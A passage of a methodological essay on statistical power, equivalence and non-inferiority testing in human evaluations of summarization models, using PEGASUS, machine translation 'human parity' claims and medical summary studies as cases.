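A paired t-test divides the mean difference by its standard error to get t, which determines the p-value for a given number of documents. The standard error can therefore be worked out from the p-value and the mean difference. With 100 documents, a p-value of 0.0001 means that t was about 4.05. The mean difference was 0.5, so the standard error was 0.5 ÷ 4.05, or about 0.12. The same steps work for every comparison in the first experiment that showed a clear difference.

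| Comparison with the references | Difference | t | Standard error | Range allowed by rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, no pretraining | −1.8 | 12.9 | 0.14 | 0.13 to 0.15 |
| XSum, no pretraining | −1.0 | 7.0 | 0.14 | 0.13 to 0.16 |
| CNN/DailyMail, pretrained on news | 0.5 | 4.05 | 0.12 | 0.10 to 0.15 |
| CNN/DailyMail, pretrained on web pages | 0.4 | 2.7 | 0.15 | 0.11 to 0.19 |
| CNN/DailyMail, no pretraining | −0.2 | 1.9 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.16 |

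The table ignores the sign of t. The paper gives averages to one decimal place, so each average could be off by up to 0.05, and a difference between two of them by up to 0.1. This hardly matters for a difference of 1.8, but a printed difference of 0.2 could be anything from 0.1 to 0.3. The p-values are also rounded, which widens the ranges slightly. The three largest differences give the most reliable estimates of the standard error, between 0.12 and 0.14. Since the standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of 100, the paired differences had a standard deviation of about 1.2 to 1.4 points.

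With 100 documents, a difference has to be 2.63 standard errors from zero to reach a p-value below 0.01. If the true difference were exactly that large, chance would push the measured one below the line half the time. To clear the line 80 percent of the time, the true difference has to be larger by another 0.85 standard errors or so:

minimum detectable difference = (2.63 + 0.85) × standard error

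For standard errors of 0.12 and 0.14, this gives 0.42 and 0.49 points as the smallest differences the first experiment could reliably detect at the threshold the researchers chose. At a threshold of 0.05, it could have detected differences of 0.3 to 0.4 points. If the second experiment had about 60 pairs of scores for each comparison, with the same spread, the smallest difference it could reliably detect was about 0.6 points.

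The next table shows the chance that the first experiment would have detected a model that was truly worse than the references, assuming a standard error of 0.13.

| True deficit | Chance of detection at p < 0.05 | Chance of detection at p < 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 12% | 3% |
| 0.2 points | 33% | 14% |
| 0.3 points | 63% | 38% |
| 0.4 points | 86% | 67% |
| 0.5 points | 97% | 89% |

A model that was 0.2 points worse than the human writers would have passed as their equal about six times out of seven. Researchers treat gaps of this size as findings, though it is debatable whether 0.2 points matters. In the 2026 comparison of five language models with human writers, the references' leads on informativeness and faithfulness ranged from 0.17 to 0.51 points. Most of that range is too small for the PEGASUS design to detect reliably.

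To detect a deficit of 0.2 points at p < 0.01 with 80 percent power, the researchers would have needed about 500 documents for each dataset, at a cost of 1,500 dollars instead of 300 before Amazon's commission. Detecting a deficit of 0.1 points would have taken about 2,000 documents, because halving the difference quadruples the number needed.

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* warns against computing a study's power after the fact by assuming that the observed difference is the true one. Power computed this way only restates the p-value, so a study with a non-significant result will always seem to have had low power for the difference it found. The tables here avoid this problem because they take only the spread of the scores from the study and show power for a range of differences that someone might care about.

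Once the results are in, a confidence interval is more useful than a power calculation. The XSum tie in the first experiment had a p-value of 0.6, which corresponds to a difference of about 0.07 points, too small to show after rounding. The paper doesn't report its direction. If PEGASUS was behind, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.33 points worse than the references to 0.19 points better. The Reddit tie gives almost the same interval. So the first experiment provides some evidence against a large deficit on these two datasets, though weaker evidence than "at least as good as" suggests. A reader who knew only the minimum detectable difference might dismiss this evidence.

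Low power also exaggerates the differences that reach significance. Suppose PEGASUS's true lead on CNN/DailyMail was 0.3 points. The first experiment would have found a significant lead only 38 percent of the time, when chance pushed the measured lead above 0.34 points. Those significant leads would have averaged about 0.43 points. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* calls this exaggeration a Type-M error, for magnitude. It may partly explain why PEGASUS led by 0.5 points in the first experiment and by 0.1 in the second.

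### If three people did all the rating

These estimates assume that many different people took part, but the PEGASUS paper doesn't report how many did. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* surveyed papers from a large 2019 conference on language processing and found 51 experiments with Likert ratings. These experiments came from 41 papers and included 117 comparisons between models, 69 percent of which used at most 100 documents or other items. The most common design was 100 items with three ratings each, as in the PEGASUS study, and the most common number of different raters was also three.

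To estimate the power of this design, the researchers first estimated how much ratings vary by fitting mixed-effects models to several large sets of ratings, in which many people had scored the output of many systems. They then used these estimates to simulate new studies in which one system really was better. For each combination of number of raters, number of items and size of the true difference, they ran 200 simulated studies and counted how many found a significant difference in the right direction.

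With the amount of variation typical of most of their datasets, three raters and 100 items gave too little power unless the true difference was at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5, which is more than the gap on CNN/DailyMail between PEGASUS and the model without pretraining. In a more favourable setting, where ratings varied less, detecting a difference of 0.2 points on the five-point scale with 100 items still required at least ten ratings per item.

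The figure of 0.8 points is nearly twice the 0.4 to 0.5 points that the PEGASUS p-values imply, although the simulations used the easier threshold of 0.05. The difference comes mostly from raters' taste. The simulations assume that the same three people rate every item, and that these people differ in how much they favour one system over the other, with a standard deviation of 0.11 on the 0-to-1 scale. Putting the published settings into the formula for the uncertainty of the average gives:

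- 0.0040 from the raters' tastes (0.11² ÷ 3);
- 0.0002 from the items (0.14² ÷ 100);
- 0.0005 from the noise in 600 individual scores (2 × 0.26² ÷ 300).

The total variance is 0.0047, which gives a standard error of 0.068, or 0.27 on a five-point scale. That is twice the value recovered from the PEGASUS results. Raters' taste accounts for about 86 percent of the variance, so even an unlimited number of documents would reduce the standard error only from 0.27 to 0.25.

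More raters would greatly reduce the standard error. If 60 people each rated five documents, the first term would shrink to 0.0002 and the standard error to about 0.12 points. That is close to the PEGASUS value, but it doesn't show that PEGASUS had 60 raters, because a t-test on document scores doesn't account for raters' taste, however many people took part.

The PEGASUS study's minimum detectable difference therefore lies between about 0.4 points, if dozens of people shared the work, and about 0.9 points at the 0.01 threshold, if three people did nearly all of it. The simulations are limited because they assume the ratings follow a bell curve and take their settings from a handful of datasets that include translations and chatbot replies as well as summaries. The 0.9-point figure is an estimate of what could have happened, not a measurement of this study.

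The same survey found that researchers rarely considered any of this. Only 24 percent of the rating experiments, including those that asked for a direct choice between systems, reported any significance test. One paper mentioned a power analysis but gave too little detail to show the method.

### Evidence from real summaries

Simulations depend on their assumptions, but researchers with enough real ratings can measure statistical power directly. Liu and colleagues did this in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*. They split each reference summary into short facts, such as "David Ospina plays for Arsenal", and had crowd workers check which ones appeared in each machine-written summary. A summary's score was the share of facts found in it. Workers agreed on these checks much more than they do on overall quality, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.75. For CNN/DailyMail, the researchers collected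 scores for 12 systems on the same 500 articles.

To find out how a smaller study would have fared, they:

1. picked two systems and drew a random sample of, say, 100 of the articles, allowing repeats;
2. tested whether the two systems' scores differed significantly on that sample;
3. repeated this many times and took the share of significant results as the power.

The researchers grouped pairs of systems by the difference in their ROUGE-1 recall, the share of the reference's words that a summary contains. When two systems were 1 or 2 points apart, 100 articles gave a statistical power of about 0.20, and 500 articles raised it only to about 0.50. With 50 to 100 articles, which they found to be the usual size in recent work, power reached 0.80 only for systems more than 5 points apart.

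Five points is a large improvement. Pretraining and a larger model together raised the ROUGE-1 score of Zhang and colleagues' summaries on CNN/DailyMail by 5.9 points, from 38.3 to 44.2 (measured as F1 rather than recall). A typical rating study of 100 documents can therefore reliably detect an improvement about as large as the one from PEGASUS, but will usually miss the smaller improvements that most new models make.

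This result doesn't transfer directly to a comparison with human writers. The score measures how much of the reference's content a summary contains, so the reference itself would always get a perfect score. The method also assumes that any two systems differ. That is reasonable for separately trained models, but a comparison between a model and a human is meant to test whether they differ.

Ratings of overall quality might have even more power than these numbers suggest. When Liu and colleagues had workers score summaries from 1 to 5 without a reference, the scores separated the systems more easily than scores for similarity to the reference did. But the scores given without a reference were also the ones that rose with summary length. Some of the extra power may therefore come from detecting which system writes more, and that does little to show which one writes better.

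*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) finds that many comparisons of text-generating models, even those with plenty of ratings, would need far more to detect a difference reliably. It concludes that human ratings should not count as reliable evidence for or against an improvement unless the researchers justify, with a pilot study or a power analysis for example, that their study could have detected one. Applied strictly, this standard would rule out the whole PEGASUS study as evidence, including the CNN/DailyMail lead, which seems too harsh. A p-value of 0.0001 is strong evidence of a difference whether or not anyone calculated power in advance, though readers should distrust the exact size of that difference. The standard makes much more sense for the XSum and Reddit ties, because a tie is informative only if the study would have detected a difference.

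### The researchers' reruns

The PEGASUS paper reports that its conclusions held up in repeat experiments with new workers, which is a good answer to some of these doubts. If the ties had come from a few careless workers or a few with odd tastes, the repeat would probably have exposed it. The scores of the model without pretraining also show that the raters were paying attention, at least on XSum and Reddit, because random clicking would almost never produce a p-value of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

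But a study with low power can repeatedly find a tie even when there is a real difference. If PEGASUS really was 0.2 points worse than the references, each run would have had a 14 percent chance of detecting the difference. Two independent runs would both miss it about 74 percent of the time, and three would all miss it about 64 percent of the time. Reruns on the same documents are also not fully independent, since a sample of articles that happened to suit PEGASUS would suit it in every run.

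The reruns could have settled much of this if the researchers had combined the scores instead of comparing each run's conclusion. Three runs with new workers would have given each summary nine ratings, reducing the effect of noise in individual scores and of any one person's taste. Readers can't combine the scores themselves because they don't have the figures.

The closest thing to a published rerun is the fully trained PEGASUS model, which appears in both experiments. As the researchers say, the conclusion was the same both times on all three datasets, but the sizes of the differences changed. From the first experiment to the second, the model's rating relative to the references rose by 0.2 points on XSum and fell by 0.4 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.5 on Reddit. With standard errors of about 0.13 and 0.17, chance would typically move it by about 0.2 points. Two of the three shifts are around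 twice that, which is more than one would expect if the results were "very similar". However, the second experiment isn't a clean repeat of the first, because the other summaries on the page had changed and its averages cover partly different documents.

Averaged over the two experiments, with more weight on the more precise first one, PEGASUS's Reddit summaries scored 0.1 to 0.2 points below the human-written ones. The standard error is just over 0.1, so a tie can't be ruled out. Neither experiment could have reliably detected a gap this small.

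## From "not significantly worse" to parity

PEGASUS tied with the references on XSum, but the study was too small to rule out a deficit of about 0.3 points. To support a claim of parity, researchers need a test that a small study tends to fail instead of pass. Statisticians developed such tests for medicine, where the maker of a generic drug has to show that the drug acts like the original.

### Four claims

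Researchers who compare the ratings of a model's summaries with those of the references can make four different claims. Each claim has its own null hypothesis, the statement the data would have to make implausible. Two of the claims also need a margin, the largest difference that people agree in advance to ignore.

| Claim | Null hypothesis | What the data have to show |
|---|---|---|
| No significant difference | The true mean difference is zero | Nothing: the test fails to reject the null hypothesis |
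| The model is non-inferior | The model is worse by at least the margin | Any deficit is smaller than the margin |
| The two are equivalent | The model is worse or better by at least the margin | Any difference, in either direction, is smaller than the margin |
| The model is better | The model is no better than the references | The model's lead is greater than zero |

Researchers who hope to find "no significant difference" are hoping that the null hypothesis is true, but a significance test can only reject a null hypothesis, never confirm it. The psychologist Daniël Lakens points out in the blog post *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* that a study with low power may give a non-significant result even if there is a real effect.

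In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), summaries by experts averaged 8.14 out of 10 for usefulness, and those by Sonnet, an Anthropic model, averaged 7.34. The p-value was 0.057, and the paper reports no significant difference. If that p-value comes from an ordinary two-sided test, the 95 percent interval runs from about 1.6 points worse than the experts to 0.02 points better, so almost every plausible value puts Sonnet below the experts. Another 2026 comparison reports the same kind of result in its title, *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts*.

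A non-inferiority result shows that the model is not much worse than the human writers. It leaves open whether the model is better, so it can't show that the two are equal. One non-inferiority study is nonetheless titled *ChatGPT-4 and Human Researchers Are Equal in Writing Scientific Introduction Sections*.

A claim that the model is better needs no margin. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, physicians compared one-line summaries of 99 cases written by the model and by other physicians. They scored the model's summaries 0.78 points higher for accuracy (95 percent interval, 0.50 to 1.06), which is good evidence of a lead in accuracy scores. But they preferred the model's summary in 50 cases and the physician's in 38, and the interval for the model's share of those preferences, 46 to 67 percent, includes an even split.

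### Two one-sided tests

A non-inferiority test moves the null hypothesis from zero to the edge of the margin. An equivalence test does this at both edges, so it consists of two one-sided tests (TOST). Donald Schuirmann described the procedure in 1987 for comparing versions of a drug. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explained it to psychologists, who often took a non-significant result as proof that an effect was absent. According to *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a textbook chapter, the approach became popular only when researchers began to repeat doubtful experiments, including one in which people had apparently predicted the future, and needed a way to interpret failures to find an effect.

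For a model and a set of references, the procedure is:

1. Choose a margin before collecting any ratings.
2. Add the margin to the mean paired difference and divide by the standard error. The result is a t value that measures how far the data lie above the largest tolerable deficit.
3. Find the one-sided p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this good for the model if its true deficit were equal to the margin. If p is below 0.05, the model is non-inferior.
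4. For equivalence, also subtract the margin from the mean difference and divide by the standard error. This gives the probability of a result at least this bad for the model if its true lead were equal to the margin.
5. Declare equivalence only if both p-values are below 0.05.

The two tests don't need the stricter threshold that running two tests usually calls for, because both have to succeed. A model whose true deficit equals the margin has at most a 5 percent chance of passing the first test, and having to pass the second as well cannot raise that chance. *Introduction to Equivalence Testing with TOSTER* states that someone who follows the procedure will not be wrong more often, in the long run, than the chosen error rate.

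A shortcut is to calculate the 90 percent confidence interval for the mean difference and check whether all of it lies within the margin. This always gives the same result as the two tests, because a 90 percent interval leaves out 5 percent at each end. For non-inferiority, only the lower end matters. Many medical trials are stricter and allow an error rate of 2.5 percent on each side, which corresponds to a 95 percent interval.

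### The ten documents again

In the invented ratings of ten documents, the model's summaries scored an average of 0.1 points below the references, and the differences had a standard deviation of 0.88. Suppose the researchers had agreed on a margin of 0.25 points and larger samples gave the same mean and standard deviation.

| Documents | Ordinary two-sided p | 90 percent interval | p against a deficit of 0.25 | p against a lead of 0.25 |
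|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | −0.61 to 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.26 | −0.245 to 0.045 | 0.045 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.0003 | −0.146 to −0.054 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

With ten documents, neither one-sided test succeeds, so the study hasn't shown that the model is worse or that it is good enough. The only sensible next step is to rate more documents. A researcher who uses the ordinary test would find no significant difference in the same data and might announce human parity.

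With 100 documents, the interval fits inside the margin by 0.005 points, so the model is equivalent to the references. The model would fail under the stricter medical convention, because the 95 percent interval extends down to −0.27.

With 1,000 documents, the model is both significantly worse and equivalent. Both results can hold because the ordinary test shows that the deficit isn't zero, and the equivalence test shows that it is smaller than a quarter of a point, the margin we had agreed to ignore.

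A researcher who hopes for parity therefore has a reason to stop early under the "no significant difference" rule but to collect more ratings under the equivalence rule. The extra work is manageable if the model really is as good as the references. With this spread of scores, about 80 documents would give an 80 percent chance of showing non-inferiority at a margin of 0.25, and about 110 would give the same chance of showing equivalence. If the model is truly 0.1 points worse, non-inferiority takes about 215 documents, because the true difference is closer to the margin. The PEGASUS ratings varied more than the invented ones. If PEGASUS scored slightly below the references on XSum, the 90 percent interval for the difference reached down to about −0.29, so the tie would have failed at a margin of 0.25 and passed at 0.3.

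### Where the margin comes from

Nothing in the example justifies 0.25. There are at least three sensible ways to choose a number, and each can go wrong.

One way to set the margin is to measure the gap between two human writers. If readers would accept a summary from either of two professionals, and one averages 0.3 points more than the other, a model within 0.3 points of the better one is doing as well as people do. This only works if both writers are competent, because a poor one makes the margin too wide. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, raters gave one human translation of a set of news articles 68.5 out of 100 and another 62.1. The second was the official reference from a translation contest, and it contained known errors. With the 6.4-point gap between them as the margin, the contest's best machine from the year before would have reached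 parity, since it scored 62.3, which is 6.2 points below the better translation.

Another way to set the margin is to find the smallest difference that readers notice. Researchers could show people pairs of summaries whose average scores differ by known amounts, and set the margin just below the gap at which people start to prefer the higher-scoring one. Medicine similarly uses the smallest change that matters to a patient, but not all trials keep their margins below it. *Efficacy of Digital Speech Therapy for Poststroke Dysarthria* set a margin of 19 points on a 100-point scale of how intelligible patients' speech is, while recent estimates of the smallest important difference were about 7 to 15 points. A therapy could therefore count as non-inferior even if patients spoke noticeably less clearly. *A feasibility study*, which compares two ways of training surgeons in virtual reality, used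 a margin of 20 points because that was the smallest step on the simulator's scale. Earlier work had found that 20 points was also enough to tell novices from experts. The paper rightly calls the margin provisional.

Practical benefits can also justify a margin. A hospital might accept slightly worse summaries if they save doctors an hour a day, just as a patient might accept a slightly less effective drug with fewer side effects. This is a good reason to use a model, but it only shows that the summaries are good enough given the time they save, which is a weaker claim than that they are as good as a doctor's.

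How large a study researchers can run often influences the margin too. *WIse CHoices in the ICU (WICH‐ICU)*, the plan for a trial of cutting unnecessary tests in Swedish intensive care, gives this as one of its reasons for tolerating up to 3 percentage points of extra mortality, since a margin of 1 or 2 points would have required a trial several times larger. Lakens suggests that researchers with no theoretical or practical basis for a margin use the smallest effect that their study has enough power to detect. In the invented example, this gives a margin of about 0.25 points for 100 documents and nearly 0.9 for ten. Such a margin accurately reflects what a study can detect, but it is a poor standard for human parity because the smallest study gets the most lenient margin.

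#### What a quarter of a point means

A margin on an average score, like the average itself, doesn't show how the deficit is distributed across summaries. Most readers would tolerate a model that scores one point below the reference on one summary in four, but would refuse to use one that drops from a 4 to a 1 on one summary in twelve, even though both have a mean deficit of 0.25 points.

*Interpreting Non-Inferiority Across Effect Scales*, a paper on trials in critically ill children, recommends translating results into counts of patients. "One in every seven children might experience an avoidable intubation" is more informative to a family than a risk difference of 15 percent. Counts would also help in evaluating summaries. Researchers could set one margin for the average rating and another for the share of summaries with a serious error, and require a model to meet both.

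#### Is any margin arbitrary?

The 100-document study passes at a margin of 0.25 but would have failed at 0.24. Nothing about readers or summaries justifies choosing one margin over the other, and a researcher who wants to pass can always argue for 0.3. A sceptic could conclude that a significance test at least avoids such choices.

But a study that doesn't state a margin still applies one. Under the "no significant difference" rule, the model in the example passes as long as its measured deficit is below about 0.63 points with ten documents, 0.17 points with 100 and 0.05 points with 1,000. These margins depend on how many documents the budget covers, and readers never see them and nobody has to justify them.

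This reply shows that stating a margin is better than hiding it, but not that any particular margin is right, so the sceptic can still worry that researchers will pick a convenient one. Researchers can reduce that worry by publishing the margin and their reasons for it before they collect ratings, and by reporting the whole confidence interval afterwards. A reader who thinks 0.25 is too lenient can then see that the interval ends at −0.245 and reject the claim.

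Wei and colleagues connect the choice of margin to the size of the study. They write that an evaluation should ideally be sensitive enough that any difference it misses is too small to matter in practice. They found that Microsoft's comparisons of translation systems were much less sensitive than this. For English to German, the typical difference between two systems was 0.7 points out of 100, but the comparisons could reliably detect only differences of 3.5 points or more. For most of the language pairs they list, fewer than half of the comparisons were significant. If "no significant difference" meant parity, most of those systems would be at parity with each other.

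### The dispute over translation

This argument arose in machine translation before it did in summarization. In 2018, *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* reported that a Microsoft system had reached human parity, and gave two definitions of the term. Under the intuitive definition, a bilingual person judges a human translation to be "equivalent" to the machine's. Under the second, which the researchers tested, the scores of the human and machine translations show no statistically significant difference. Meeting the second definition means only that the test found no difference, which doesn't establish the equivalence that the first requires.

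The study was otherwise careful. Bilingual crowd workers saw a Chinese sentence with one translation and used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately it conveyed the meaning. The researchers mixed in deliberately damaged translations to catch inattentive workers and adjusted the scores for each worker's strictness. Each source of translations received at least 1,827 ratings. The best system averaged 69.0 and the professional translation 68.5. The researchers added that this didn't mean the machine was better than people, and that the result might not hold for other subjects or languages.

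Their repeat runs also show how unstable the definition is. They compared the systems with another human translation, made by correcting Google Translate's output. In the first round of ratings, Microsoft's systems scored significantly higher than this translation. In the second round, with the same sentences and translations and nearly the same workers, the difference was not significant. By the tested definition, the systems had gone from beating these human translators to being at parity with them.

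Still, the main result would probably have passed an equivalence test. After adjustment for strictness, the best system scored 0.017 standard deviations above the professional translation. If the ratings were independent, the 90 percent interval would be narrow, from about −0.04 to 0.07 standard deviations. The true interval is wider because the pooled ratings came from three rounds on the same sentences. But the number of ratings was not the claim's main weakness.

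Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, suspected that the raters could not detect the machine's mistakes because they saw only single sentences. They paid professional translators, who had 13.7 years of experience on average, about $189 each to compare the same human and machine translations. For each text, the translators chose the better version or declared a tie. Four judged which version better expressed the Chinese original, and another four saw only the English and judged which was better written. Each rated 55 whole articles and 120 single sentences. A few of the items contained a translation with its words shuffled, to identify raters who weren't reading carefully.

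| Judgement | Preferred human | Preferred machine | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning, single sentences | 86 | 103 | 0.244 |
| Meaning, whole articles | 104 | 74 | below 0.05 |
| English, single sentences | 106 | 66 | below 0.01 |
| English, whole articles | 99 | 44 | below 0.001 |

When the professionals judged the meaning of single sentences, the question closest to Microsoft's, they also found no significant difference, and they chose the machine translation more often than the human one. When they saw whole articles, they preferred the human translation. One article about a mobile app shows why. The human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. The machine, which translated each sentence separately, called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater who sees only one of these sentences has little reason to object to the name, but someone who reads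 the whole article may think it is about three apps.

The retest has weaknesses too. Läubli and colleagues had to drop the single-sentence results of four of their eight translators, who had already seen some of the sentences in full articles. The translators also agreed with each other only slightly to moderately (a Cohen's kappa, a measure similar to alpha, of 0.13 to 0.32). If every choice is treated as independent, the shift in judgements of meaning, from 46 percent in favour of the human version to 58 percent, has a p-value of about 0.01. With so few translators, the evidence is weaker than that. But the translators preferred the human English in both single sentences and full articles, so the case against parity doesn't depend only on the shift.

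Antonio Toral and colleagues retested the claim in the same year and also examined which language the texts were first written in. Some of the "Chinese" articles in the contest had started out in English, so the machine was translating a translation, and the English original was used as the human version. Läubli and colleagues had avoided this problem by using only articles first written in Chinese. When Toral's group did the same, they also found that the machine had not reached human parity.

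In a footnote, Läubli and colleagues point out that the word "parity" may lead readers to expect evidence of equivalence, which Microsoft's definition doesn't require. Adding an equivalence margin would have fixed the definition but not the experiment, because an equivalence test can show that two sets of scores are close without showing that the raters could see how the texts differ.

The same is true of summaries, and careless rating adds to the problem by shrinking the measured gap. If 40 percent of the ratings were random clicks, a true deficit of 0.4 points would appear as 0.24, and with enough documents the model would pass as equivalent at a margin of 0.25. Researchers can guard against this by including summaries known to be somewhat worse and checking that the raters score them lower.

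### Margins in studies of medical summaries

*Comparison of AI-assisted and human-generated plain language summaries for Cochrane reviews* (Devane, Pope and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised non-inferiority trial, a design borrowed from medical research. Cochrane publishes reviews of medical evidence, each with a summary for the general public. The researchers recruited 465 adults through Prolific and gave each summaries of the same three reviews. One group read Cochrane's published versions, and the other read versions that people had produced with ChatGPT.

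The researchers tested comprehension with ten multiple-choice questions instead of asking for opinions. They set a margin of 10 percentage points, or one question in ten, and registered the trial in advance. The group with the AI-assisted summaries averaged 88.9 percent and the other group 89.0 percent. The 95 percent interval for the difference ran from −1.9 to 2.0 points, far inside the margin.

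A ten-point margin is wide, since a summary that left every reader with one more wrong answer would have been right at the limit. The width hardly matters here, because the interval would also have satisfied a margin of 2.5 points. Random clicking could not explain the result, as it would not produce scores near 89 percent. Easy questions could explain it. If most people can answer nearly everything after reading either version, the test can reveal little about which one explains the evidence better.

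The trial also illustrates the difference between the first two claims in the table. The researchers estimated the school grade a reader would need to understand each text, and set a non-inferiority margin of one grade. The AI-assisted summaries averaged grade 8.20 and the human ones 8.38, with a p-value of 0.722. Under the PEGASUS paper's rule, that would be a success. But the 95 percent interval for the difference extended to 1.72 grades, so the data couldn't rule out that the AI-assisted summaries were more than one grade harder to read, and the researchers reported that they had not shown non-inferiority. The interval is wide because each text has only one reading level, and the trial had only three texts on each side.

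Using only those three reviews also limits the main result. The final analysis included 453 people, enough to learn a lot about readers, but the trial provides little evidence about how the method would do on other reviews. It did not test a model working alone, either. Under the protocol published in 2025, two experts checked each draft, and the model could revise it up to three times. The checks found numerical errors, which people corrected before any participant saw the summaries.

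In *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025) tested uncorrected output by comparing 18 published summaries with 18 that ChatGPT-4o had written from the reviews' abstracts. Thirteen people scored the summaries from 1 to 10. The researchers chose a margin of 1 point to calculate how many summaries they needed, but they analysed the scores with ordinary tests for a difference and never compared a confidence interval with the margin.

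ChatGPT-4o's median score was 9 for both informativeness and level of detail, against 8 for the human authors, and all the differences were significant. The researchers say these results fall within the non-inferiority limit and conclude that the model was "equally as good as humans". If the p-values are right, the results support the stronger claim that it was better. But the p-values treat the scores as independent, and about half of the scores came from two of the researchers, who didn't know which summaries were ChatGPT's. The human authors may also have followed different instructions from ChatGPT-4o, whose prompt followed Cochrane's current guidance.

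Setting a non-inferiority margin doesn't help if researchers misinterpret the p-value. In *Comparison of medical history documentation efficiency and quality based on GPT-4o*, medical records by junior doctors averaged 89.57 points and those by GPT-4o averaged 88.94, with a margin of 5 points. The paper gives p > 0.05 as confirmation that the model was non-inferior. But in a non-inferiority test, a p-value above 0.05 means that the data have failed to rule out a deficit as large as the margin. The p-value may instead have come from an ordinary test of difference, which doesn't take the margin into account. The model may well have been non-inferior, since its average deficit was only 0.63 points, but the reported test doesn't establish this.

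*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) correctly uses a non-inferiority test, with a margin fixed in advance and 90 percent intervals, on a related question. It compares panels of language models with single physicians as judges of whether clinical summaries contain the key facts. The panels were non-inferior, but this result doesn't show whether a model is non-inferior at writing summaries.

#### Ties without a margin

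Other hospital studies report ties without first setting a margin. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Williams, Raghu Subramanian and colleagues, 2024) compares GPT-4 Turbo's summaries of 100 hospital stays with those by the patients' own doctors. Four of the study's 22 physician reviewers rated each pair without knowing which summary was which. Overall quality averaged 3.67 for the model and 3.77 for the doctors on a scale from 1 to 5 (p = 0.21), and the researchers call the two comparable.

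This case is almost the same as the invented example with 100 documents, including the deficit of 0.1 points. The p-value implies a standard error of about 0.08 and a 90 percent interval from roughly −0.23 to 0.03. The model would have passed an equivalence test with a margin of 0.25 and failed one with a margin of 0.2. The margin has to be chosen before the results are known, because anyone choosing now would know which of the two the model passes.

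Without a margin, words like "comparable" can also cover sizable differences. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* describes model and physician scores as being in a comparable range of 4 to 5, although readability averaged 4.00 for the model and 4.64 for the physicians. The paper does add that the model's notes were of lower quality.

The most important result of the discharge study would not have shown up in a test of overall quality alone. Williams and colleagues found that the model's summaries were more concise and coherent than the doctors' but scored 0.41 points lower for comprehensiveness, well outside a quarter-point margin. They contained 2.91 errors on average, against 1.82 in the doctors' summaries. Most of the additional errors were omissions. The model invented slightly fewer facts than the doctors, though that difference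 was not significant. Reviewers rated the potential for harm as low for both, at 0.84 for the model and 0.36 for the doctors on a scale from 0 to 7. Whether an extra error per summary is tolerable depends on who checks the text before the patient goes home.

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, a study of 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch hospital, also found no significant difference in total scores (p = 0.34) when eight clinicians rated completeness, correctness and conciseness. Higher scores for conciseness offset the model's lower scores for completeness. But both clinicians reviewing a pair trusted the doctor's version in 95.5 percent of cases and the model's in 85.3 percent. Even at the end of a rough 90 percent interval most favourable to the model, that gap is about 6 percentage points, so the model would not have met a 5-point margin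 on trust.

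## How reference summaries differ between news and Reddit datasets

In these hospital studies, doctors wrote the human summaries for other clinicians, and clinicians judged them. The journalists and Reddit users who wrote the PEGASUS references had no such connection with the raters. The PEGASUS study defines "human performance" as the average score of those references, so if raters give them a 3 out of 5, a model needs only a 3 to match it.

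### Highlights without a headline

CNN and the Daily Mail publish a few bullet points, called highlights, with their articles. According to *XL-Sum* (2021), which introduces a collection of BBC summaries in 44 languages, the makers of CNN/DailyMail joined each article's highlights to form its reference summary. Visitors to the original web page usually saw the headline before the highlights, but the dataset leaves the headline out.

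*Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) includes the reference summary for an article about a pink Hermes handbag on sale for £140,000. The summary begins with a "rare tote" too exclusive for shops, calls it a good investment, and ends by mentioning that Kim Kardashian and Victoria Beckham are fans of Hermes. It never says that Hermes made the bag, presumably because the headline did. A rater reading the three sentences as a paragraph has to guess how the last one relates to the others. The Wallenda reference, which never mentions the wheel, probably has the same problem.

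In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI asked trained raters to score CNN/DailyMail summaries from 1 to 7. The reference summaries averaged 5.54, lower than the 6.23 average for summaries that copied the first three sentences of the article.

This result surprised the researchers, so they checked a sample of 143 comparisons. The copied sentences led by at least 3 points in 20 of them, while the reference had a similar lead in only seven. Of the 20 references that lost badly, 13 left out a key point and 10 contained information that wasn't in the article. Excluding these 20 cases would have narrowed the gap between the references and the copied sentences by about half a point, which is most of it. A model can therefore beat the average reference score without writing better than a journalist usually does, as long as it avoids very poor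 summaries.

The references began as bullet points, so the researchers had told raters to give less weight to how smoothly the sentences flowed. Awkward prose therefore probably wasn't the main problem.

Length could also explain the gap in scores. The copied sentences averaged 475 characters and the references 314. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that the copied summaries gained 0.34 points for every extra 100 characters. Shortening them by 161 characters to match the references would therefore lower their score by 0.55 points (1.61 × 0.34) to 5.68, only slightly above the references.

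By this estimate, length accounts for about four-fifths of the gap, but the 20 bad references also account for most of it. These explanations overlap because leaving out a key point makes a reference shorter.

Length can't explain every lead over the references. T5, a model fine-tuned on the CNN/DailyMail references, outscored them with an average of 5.92, although its summaries were almost the same length (316 characters). A model trained on thousands of references probably learns what they have in common and few of their individual faults, because nobody can tell from an article which unsupported detail a journalist will add or which point the headline has already covered. T5 also copied much more from the articles than the journalists did, which makes factual errors less likely.

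### A first sentence cut from its article

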